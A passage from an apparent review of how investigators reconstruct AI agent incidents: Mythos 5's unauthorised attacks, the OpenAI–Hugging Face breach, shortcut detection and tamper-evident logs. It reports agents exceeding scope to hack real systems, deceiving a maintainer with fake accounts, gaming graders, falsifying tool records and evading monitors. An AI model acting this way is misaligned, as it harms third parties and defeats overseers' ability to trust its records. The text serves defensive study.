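These two results are the best support for Anthropic's judgement that the model was reckless. Signs of a real target didn't reduce the attacks, which suggests Mythos 5 wasn't attacking only because it thought the target was simulated. The plain statement that the target was real did stop it, which suggests it wasn't willing to attack systems it knew were real. The pattern fits a model that keeps pursuing its task while there is any doubt that the harm is real.

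The answers Mythos 5 gave to follow-up questions are weaker support. Anthropic paused the saved run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the upload, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model knowingly risked harm. But the question was not part of the original run and may have introduced the idea. Anthropic also found that rewording the question changed the answers.

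A simpler explanation than disregard for risk is that Mythos 5 may have given too little weight to anything it hadn't read recently, which would look reckless from outside whatever the model believed. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of continuations when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

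Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents. Concealment is easier to check for than recklessness, because an act such as deleting a log would normally require a tool call that appears in the trajectory. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was candid. When Anthropic presented its follow-up question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. That would be a lack of candour, but not evidence that the model hid anything during the run, when nobody was asking it questions.

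### Similar attacks with different explanations

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Unlike Mythos 5, it recognised that the company was real. When questioned afterwards, it said so 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it had authorisation. Anthropic's re-runs support this account. Adding a record that showed the company was a long-established business hardly changed how often the model accessed the site (from 69% to 67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading.

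In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original trajectory alone gives too favourable a picture of the model's judgement.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate set of runs, in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. The fake accounts were deceptive towards the maintainer, so the September assessment's finding of no concealment doesn't apply here.

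In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that run for AISI. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent continued from, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more edits, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

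This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the model, but the position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while AISI's edits were in a summary followed by up to 50 more turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it carry on with the task. For instance, it treated the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use coding assistants have such files too. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is partly to be expected, because the maintainer was real and a false conclusion is harder to support with valid arguments. The comparison between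 models is better evidence, because Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

### What written reasoning leaves out

The AISI investigation also shows how much the reasoning can omit. The models that continued the attack wrote anything about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of their attacking runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, they may have considered harm without writing about it, or may not have considered it at all. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the investigated models' own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify.

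*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The problem may be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

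An explicit statement in an agent's reasoning is more informative than silence. If the agent writes that an action is forbidden and then takes it, that is strong evidence that it knew the action was forbidden. An investigator can't conclude that an agent was unaware of the rules just because its reasoning doesn't mention them.

Reasoning can also mislead the person or model reading it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model hadn't written in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. It makes sense to judge the actions first without the reasoning, then read the reasoning and see what changes.

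### Translating activations into text

Investigators examine activations for evidence that doesn't rely on what the model wrote. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, and the descriptions sometimes include made-up details.

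Anthropic applied the tool to 234 actions in the PyPI run where Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the descriptions indicated that something was real, although the nearby text contained no such doubt. This could mean the model privately suspected the truth, but the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool produces such descriptions when the environment really is simulated.

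Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalising in the model's answers to follow-up questions and found stable ones in 103 of 2,430 (4%). Some descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing". This phrase may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive and trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers more, which researchers have more experience interpreting.

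### HackTrace

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, used activations for the narrower task of detecting shortcuts while an agent writes code. They collected 173,561 trajectories of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solving programming-contest problems in up to three turns. In some runs the model could edit the tests as well as its solution, and in others the tests were read-only. The prompts encouraged shortcuts. With a neutral prompt, shortcuts appeared in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs.

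HackTrace's main activation detector takes the activations for each token from two of the network's layers and converts them into a single number:

uᵢ = w · hᵢ + b,

where hᵢ is the normalised list of activations for token i, and w and b are values learned in training. The score for the agent's latest turn is the average of the eight highest uᵢ. A few suspicious tokens can therefore raise the score of a long and otherwise ordinary program. The detector can also score code before the agent has finished writing it.

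GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the trajectories. The rest had failed the visible tests without changing them, and the researchers counted these as honest. Each trajectory has two labels:

- **Attempt:** the final files contain a shortcut, such as a hard-coded answer or an altered test.
- **Success:** the files contain a shortcut, and the program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones.

The choice of training label strongly affects how well a detector recognises attempts. The test runs with editable tests included 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes, so training on success would teach a detector to treat most attempts as harmless. Terminal-Wrench's labels similarly count failed cheating as non-hacks. Detectors trained on success had an AUC of between 0.13 and 0.65 for recognising attempts, where a value below 0.5 means that a detector usually rated honest runs as more suspicious.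 When the researchers trained the same detectors on attempts, all of them reached at least 0.946.

The next table compares HackTrace with detectors that read only the finished files. Jiang and colleagues calculated AUC for each problem and averaged the results, so a detector couldn't score well just by learning which problems lead to more cheating.

| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
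|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the files | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| CodeBERT, a small language model for code | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| 22 simple features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| HackTrace, activations only | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| HackTrace, activations and file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Overall, activations alone barely outperformed 22 simple features of the files. Activations helped more when the tests were read-only, but the file features did better when the agent could edit the tests, probably because an altered test is easy to see in the files. Combining the two worked best in both cases.

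A more basic limitation for an investigator is that the study's labels describe what is in the final files, so a careful reader of those files could have found every shortcut it counted. The results don't show that activations can reveal a copied solution or an agent's intent. The detector may also work poorly on other kinds of shortcuts and other benchmarks. When the researchers left altered tests out of the training data, AUC for that kind of shortcut was only 0.76 to 0.82, and on a different benchmark the main activation detector's AUC fell to 0.634.

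Jiang and colleagues also used HackTrace during training, reducing the model's reward when the detector found signs of a shortcut. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and HackTrace remained accurate. When the researchers used the word-frequency detector in the same way, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Before relying on a detector, an investigator should therefore find out whether the developer trained the model against it.

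In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to explain models completely to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read activations, because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. An investigator can use these tools to find leads, but needs other evidence to support a finding about intent because the tools still need improvement and evaluation.

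## Reconstructing the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An investigator can usually explain an agent's run from its trajectory alone, but that wasn't possible for the July 2026 incident because an agent's actions often depended on messages from dozens of others. During a security benchmark, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

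Three investigations followed. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion into its systems, OpenAI investigated its own agents, and a third team, from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain how they reached their findings and describe several mistakes they made.

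### From a message board to an attack

In the ExploitGym benchmark, each agent has to exploit one specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack used an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the specified vulnerability doesn't allow a break-in. The benchmark's developers put the share at 30–40%. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

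The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package repository they all shared. On the evening of 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could create folders there and used a folder's name to ask for help. Other agents saw the folder and replied in the same way. By the end of 13 July, they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

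According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a method within four hours that produced the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a model judge to read their trajectories and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong route. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this judge, although OpenAI hadn't set one up and they could have passed just by submitting the flags.

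This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and on 11 July agents began running their own commands on the company's production servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### How the companies connected their records

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. Three days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible, because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials from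 OpenAI's list while responding to the intrusion.

Two attackers could have stolen the same credentials, so that match alone was only a strong lead. But Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave all three traces.

OpenAI could have looked into the agents' communication much earlier. On 27 June, responders traced a scan of the research network to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signals that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't understand the message board's significance at the time.

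### Who chose the trajectories

Wijk and colleagues couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to provide. On their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, they began with about 80 trajectories and 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 trajectories and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries.

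OpenAI had picked this first set of about 285 trajectories by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. That was a sensible way to find the agents that attacked. But agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to match, so the set is poorly suited to estimating what share of the agents attacked or learning what the others were doing.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how much the set left out. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three, though OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and found the writers of 25%. It estimated from this that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant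 activity.

OpenAI invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 trajectories, some of which were also in the first set. This time OpenAI included every ExploitGym trajectory from 7 to 13 July, by either model, that contained the board's location followed by "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. Together the two sets came to about 1,300 trajectories, many of them millions of tokens long.

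The 1.2 million board entries came from a larger copy of about 20 million files and folders, made on 20 July. Nearly all the entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of folder names. After reassembly, the entries amounted to about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. An OpenAI researcher helped the team check the other 18.8 million files and folders, which didn't appear to be messages.

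### Matching messages to their writers

The board entries did not reliably show which agent had written them, because agents chose their own names and anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent apologised for accidentally impersonating another. PHASEONE, one of the most common names, belonged to particular agents, who had taken it from their task, but the investigators had misread it as a stage in a joint project.

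An analyst identified a message's writer by searching the trajectories for the tool call that created the message. The same search could show which agents had read it and what they did next. The larger set of trajectories let the team trace almost any message, and they found that a name usually belonged to one agent.

Tracing could also distinguish copying from independent invention, at least when the agents wrote down their reasons. One example is the personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for a particular agent. An agent created the first known mailbox on 9 July at 21:13, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the number of messages on the main board and came up with the same solution. In its reasoning, it described the mailbox as a new convention, so Wijk and colleagues believe it had the idea independently. Later, a third agent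 looked inside another agent's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt "this new convention". From the board alone, all three cases would look like one idea spreading.

The team could also follow instructions from agent to agent. One agent with a very large budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided up and passed on. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine agents had received work that originated with the coordinator.

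### Rebuilding the timestamps

The investigators needed the time of each action to establish who did something first, but the trajectories gave only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the time of every action within the time and computing power available.

The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They estimated the times in between from the number of steps. If the times at steps *a* and *b* are known, the estimate for a step *k* between them is

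t(k) = t(a) + [(k − a) / (b − a)] × [t(b) − t(a)].

Suppose an agent saw that it was 12:00 at step 100 and 12:20 at step 140. The formula gives 12:05 for step 110, a quarter of the way through. This assumes that every step takes equally long. If step 105 was a download that lasted 15 minutes, step 110 happened after 12:15.

The team tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The tests overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually had another close by.

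A second check used times from outside the trajectories. The investigators chose 20 actions, and OpenAI retrieved the exact time of each. For ten of them, the investigators already had a time that the agent had seen, and these times were correct to within a few seconds. For the other ten they had only estimates, which were correct to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but this check is better evidence than the 139,000 tests because it doesn't rely on the agents' own clocks.

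The reconstruction method is accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not always to determine which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose technique spread across the board. Wijk and colleagues can't explain why no other agents took up the earlier techniques, and one possibility they give is that the estimated times are wrong.

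### Estimating what was missing

With the larger set, the team repeated its completeness test on a new random sample of 100 messages. For 93 of them, an analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message. For another six, it found the likely writer but not the action, usually because the trajectory ended too early or the record had a gap, and it couldn't trace the remaining one.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, and that the trajectories capture a little over 90% of the activity there. Both conclusions are reasonable, though a sample of 100 messages leaves some uncertainty. They found the writers of 99 messages, so the true share could be as low as about 95%. They found the actions for 93, so that share could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The sample also counts messages, not agents, so the set could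 be missing a few agents that read a lot and wrote little without much effect on the result.

The test is valuable because it compares two different records, the message board and the agents' trajectories. If OpenAI had left out a group of active agents, their messages would still have been on the board without matching trajectories. But OpenAI supplied both records, and the agents could have changed the board. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board, they had administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed, and they think later changes are unlikely, though they had no trajectories from those last days to check.

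Agents also passed information outside the main board, through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the messages sent through Artifactory, and the team's own searches suggest that little communication happened elsewhere.

Most of the gaps within trajectories seem to come from resets, when an agent's container returned to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the trajectory and the agent's memory of it, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages that it had evidently written but couldn't remember sending. The team separately estimates that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

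Some agents tried to cause resets to erase the moment when they had seen a flag they weren't supposed to have. The team found no sign that any attempt had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful one would have erased some of the evidence.

### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 of the trajectories, about 7%, contain falsified records of tool calls. These records show commands that the agent didn't run, or output that its commands didn't produce. An investigator who trusted them would be wrong about what the agent did.

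All the falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests. In one, the output was a word that the recorded command couldn't have printed. The agents had to prepare each falsification through ordinary tool calls, which stayed in the trajectory, and they often discussed it in their reasoning. They made almost no effort to disguise that reasoning, even though the judge they imagined could have read it too.

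The figure of 96 is a minimum because the model that searched every trajectory missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. An earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified calls, and the team learned of them only on its third visit. If the team had published after its second visit, readers would not have known that some of the records were false.

A skilful falsification would be harder to find, so the absence of serious cases proves less than it seems to. Wijk and colleagues answer that these tests are far from a falsification that leaves no trace, and that they would have expected to see some attempts in between. That argument is fair for this group of agents, who shared their progress openly on the board, but it would be weaker for an agent working alone.

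Many agents also wanted to change what was already in their trajectories, and they edited or deleted the log files they could reach. OpenAI recorded the trajectories separately, so this did not change the copies that the investigators read.

### Analysis by a model that took part

Three people couldn't read 1,300 enormous trajectories in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided free. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. The investigators checked selected passages by hand, but admit they often had to rely on the agents' conclusions.

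Some of the agents' errors were plain mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of trajectories. In a search for agents that had thought of alerting a human, the model reported ten cases, but only three to six were real.

Errors of judgement were harder to catch. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the attacker had approval from the message board, which consisted of the other agents.

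Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that their examples may therefore make the agents look more honest and better organised than they were. They found no specific case of the model lying to them, but couldn't rule it out because other copies of it had taken part in the attack. Having the same model check the analysis gives little protection against either problem. The report doesn't describe repeating a sample of the analysis with another company's model, which would have been a useful check.

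According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran its forensic analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, so that no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company. The analysis therefore didn't depend on a model that had taken part in the attack, although Hugging Face couldn't have known that at the time.

### What OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine

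OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, and whether they had concealed anything. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI had responded, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

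Even within the agreed period, nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI had replaced the Artifactory server on 6 July after an earlier break-in by agents, and the investigators saw only one trajectory from before then. It shows an agent discovering a message board that others were already using, so the investigators couldn't determine from their evidence how agents first learned to communicate this way. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so some of the missing evidence may still exist. OpenAI's own report traces the first messages to training runs in May.

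OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say the text mentions every important omission they know of. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, and readers can't tell which ones.

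Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was the most serious limit on what they could learn about motive. They could only read what the agents had already written, whereas Anthropic tested its explanation of the PyPI attack by editing the saved run and letting Mythos 5 continue.

### Comparing the three accounts

Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions, which the company sorted into about 6,280 groups. The actions ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

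The three accounts agree on the main dates. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face timed the agents' first command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July, and Wijk and colleagues place what is very probably the same event that morning. All three accounts date the break-in to Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. Their agreement is good evidence for the outline of the attack, but they aren't fully independent. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies, and OpenAI used the group's findings in its own report.

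The two reports also differ on smaller details. OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Both could be right if most of the 14 didn't work or if the reports describe different moments, but neither explains the difference.

The counts also measure different things. The figure of 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels and includes agents that only helped, for example by searching the internet for exposed credentials, so it doesn't mean that 700 agents entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. That count is a better measure of the damage but is little help in estimating how many agents were involved.

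The more important disagreement is about motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the benchmark, but Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited information about the grader or access to it, and 89 cited solutions or other agents' trajectories. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60 and solutions or trajectories for about 30.

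The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The two aims also overlap, since another agent's trajectory might reveal both a solution and how it was graded. But the investigators' account fits the rest of the evidence better, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were sure their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

The trajectories also show fairly clearly that agents knew the attack was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Hugging Face's records could hardly have shown this reasoning.

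None of the accounts settles whether the cheating raised the agents' scores. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect something outside the runs ended them. Many of these agents probably never submitted an answer, and the team didn't closely study what the others submitted.

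### Did false records reach graders or monitors?

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their accounts of the falsified tool calls seem to contradict each other. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but Wijk and colleagues found altered output in at least 96 of the trajectories OpenAI had given them.

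Both reports can be right about graders, because the ExploitGym grader never read the trajectories, as Wijk and colleagues say. A false record could therefore have misled a later investigator without affecting the score.

OpenAI's claim about monitors is harder to accept. OpenAI researchers told the team they were running monitors over the trajectories from the incident to look for severe deception. If those monitors ran on the same copies the team received, some of their input was false. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the problem, since it had a draft describing the falsified calls a week before publication.

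The statement could still be true in two ways. The monitors may have used a separate log that the agents couldn't affect, or OpenAI may have meant only that nobody altered the log after the system wrote it. In the second case, the log would accurately record what the model sent and received but still give a false account of what the machine did. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they couldn't ask which meaning OpenAI intended. Settling the question would require comparing the 96 trajectories with the logs that the monitors read and with a separate record of the commands that ran, and neither report includes that comparison.

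## Records the agent cannot alter

Checking the falsified tool calls from July would require a separate record of the commands that ran, one the agent can't write to. Infrastructure records can meet this condition and may also include actions missing from a trajectory.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A firm claims that in March a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm. The agent's log lists three such emails, but the mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The gateway's record proves that a fourth email went out, but not who sent it or why the agent's log lacks it. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

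The agent's log alone could not have confirmed the firm's claim that every email was approved, even if it had shown three emails, all approved. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a fourth email without approval and not recorded it. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

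This argument assumes that an agent may omit actions from its log but never invents them. The falsified tool calls in July contradict that assumption, so an investigator also has to check that each logged action happened.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes it difficult to change a log afterwards without leaving a sign. Each record gets a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that investigators use to compare files, and this hash also covers the hash before it:

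h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i),

where r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined together, and h_0 is a fixed starting value.

Suppose an agent has to sort customer records into groups without looking up the answers, and the log contains four records:

1. Open `records.csv`.
2. Download `labels.json`.
3. Write `clusters.json`.
4. Submit `clusters.json`.

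If someone later changes record 2 to "Download `manual.html`", its hash will no longer match the stored h_2, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the edit. Replacing h_2 alone doesn't hide the edit, because h_3 depends on the old h_2. The editor would also have to replace h_3 and h_4. The new chain would then pass every check, and only someone with a copy of the original h_4 could tell that the log had changed.

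A hash chain can't detect entries that were wrong or missing when the log was first written. The harness might have written "Download `manual.html`" when the agent was downloading the labels, or it might have skipped the download and logged only the other three steps. Either way, it would calculate correct hashes for a false history, and the final hash would match any copy saved at the time.

Yue Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

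### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs on a four-level scale: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. The scale measures how well a log resists later changes. Even a signed log can be false from the start, for example if the agent can use the signing key and signs false records.

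To protect against someone replacing the whole chain, the log's owner can send the latest hash to an outside party, which stores it with the time and doesn't need to see the log. If the log later matches the stored hash, that proves the log existed by the recorded time and hasn't changed since. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, a timestamped hash of Buckmaster and Alpöge's draft could have proved that the draft existed before OpenAI's run without revealing the mathematics.

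Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system that does this for agents. It collects events in groups of, say, 100 and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure whose top hash covers the whole group. An auditor can check one event against the top hash without seeing the others. The system links the groups with

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1)),

where M_t is the top hash of group t, and posts each R_t to a public blockchain.

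The researchers tested the design by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. In their basic chain, each event stores only the hash of the event before it. This chain caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the last event, because no later event stored its hash. Adding the Merkle trees allowed those changes to be detected too. Neither method could detect an internally consistent second version of the log, but comparing it with the posted hashes exposed it in all ten tests.

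Anyone who controls the machine can rewrite a group of events until the group's hash leaves the machine. With one event per second and 100 events per group, they can rewrite an event for up to 100 seconds after it is recorded, or longer if the operator delays posting the hash.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper if both sides already trust it. They did not test their system against these alternatives. An outside party matters whenever the operator is under suspicion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that others still have to trust the operator if the log is kept within the operator's own systems. Blanchard's session records and OpenAI's trajectories both had this weakness.

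### Fingerprinting files in K-Dense

K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant that runs on the user's computer, keeps two records of its work. The application writes a log by watching the agent, and the agent writes a notebook. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent has no tool that writes to the log. For each tool call, the application adds a line with the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, the files that the call read or wrote, and a hash of each file's contents.

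A shell command often doesn't name the files it changes, so the application compares the project folder before and after the command. It labels the link between a step and a file "observed" if it could detect the link clearly, "inferred" if a neighbouring step might have caused the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is what the model reported.

In the notebook, the agent records hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions, and cites the files they rest on. To correct an entry, it adds a new one, and the old one stays visible with a line through it. The application uses its hashes to check the citations. If the agent fixes a bug and redraws a figure, the application marks any entry about the old figure as out of date.

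The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it could presumably still edit or delete it with a shell command, because the log sits in the project folder and the agent's commands run with the user's own permissions. The paper's title calls the notebook "hash-chained", but the system it describes hashes files and doesn't link the records to each other, so a careful edit to the log might leave no sign.

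The application can also miss changes. It overlooks a rewritten file if the size and modification time stay the same, and it doesn't yet log remote computations or the versions of software libraries. K-Dense compared the assistant with two commercial platforms on 20 research prompts, but that study scored the files each platform delivered and did not test the log.

### Comparing the agent's account with independent logs

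Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a more direct check on what an agent reports. In their Agent Execution Record, the agent writes down at each step which tools it used, why it acted, what it concluded from the result, and how that changed its plan. Meanwhile, three programs record its behaviour independently:

- A proxy copies every request to the agent's tool servers and every reply.
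- A shell logger records each command before it runs.
- A file watcher records when files appear, change or disappear.

The agent can read the logs of its calls but can't change them. After the run, another program compares the logs with the agent's account. This reveals calls the agent didn't report, as well as reported calls that are missing from the logs and may be invented. The program also compares the inputs, which would catch an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn.

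The program combines the results into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. An investigator would also need the list of mismatches, because a run with 199 matching calls and one hidden call could score close to 1 even if the hidden call were the important one.

All three recorders could miss some actions. If the agent runs a Python script that contacts a website, the shell logger records that the script started, but the request could go unrecorded.

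The logs can't confirm the agent's reasons either. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs of an agent investigating a database failure that would leave identical logs. In both, the agent checks whether the database is accepting connections, but in one it does so because its plan covers every layer of the system in turn, and in the other because an error message pointed there. So far, Vispute and Kadam have published a design and a plan for testing it, but no accuracy results.

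### How BenchShield follows a benchmark run

BenchShield uses infrastructure records to judge benchmark runs. Zheng and colleagues built it into BenchFlow, software that sets up tasks, runs agents and collects scores. There, it can record events that a trajectory normally omits, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from.

It divides a run into six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handover of the artifact, grading, collection of the score, and the release of logs or feedback. Across these stages it looks at seven conditions:

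1. Hidden material, such as the test answers, stays hidden from the agent.
2. The agent can't change anything that belongs to the grader.
3. Only the files that the task asks for pass from the agent to the grader.
4. The reported score comes from the grader's own output.
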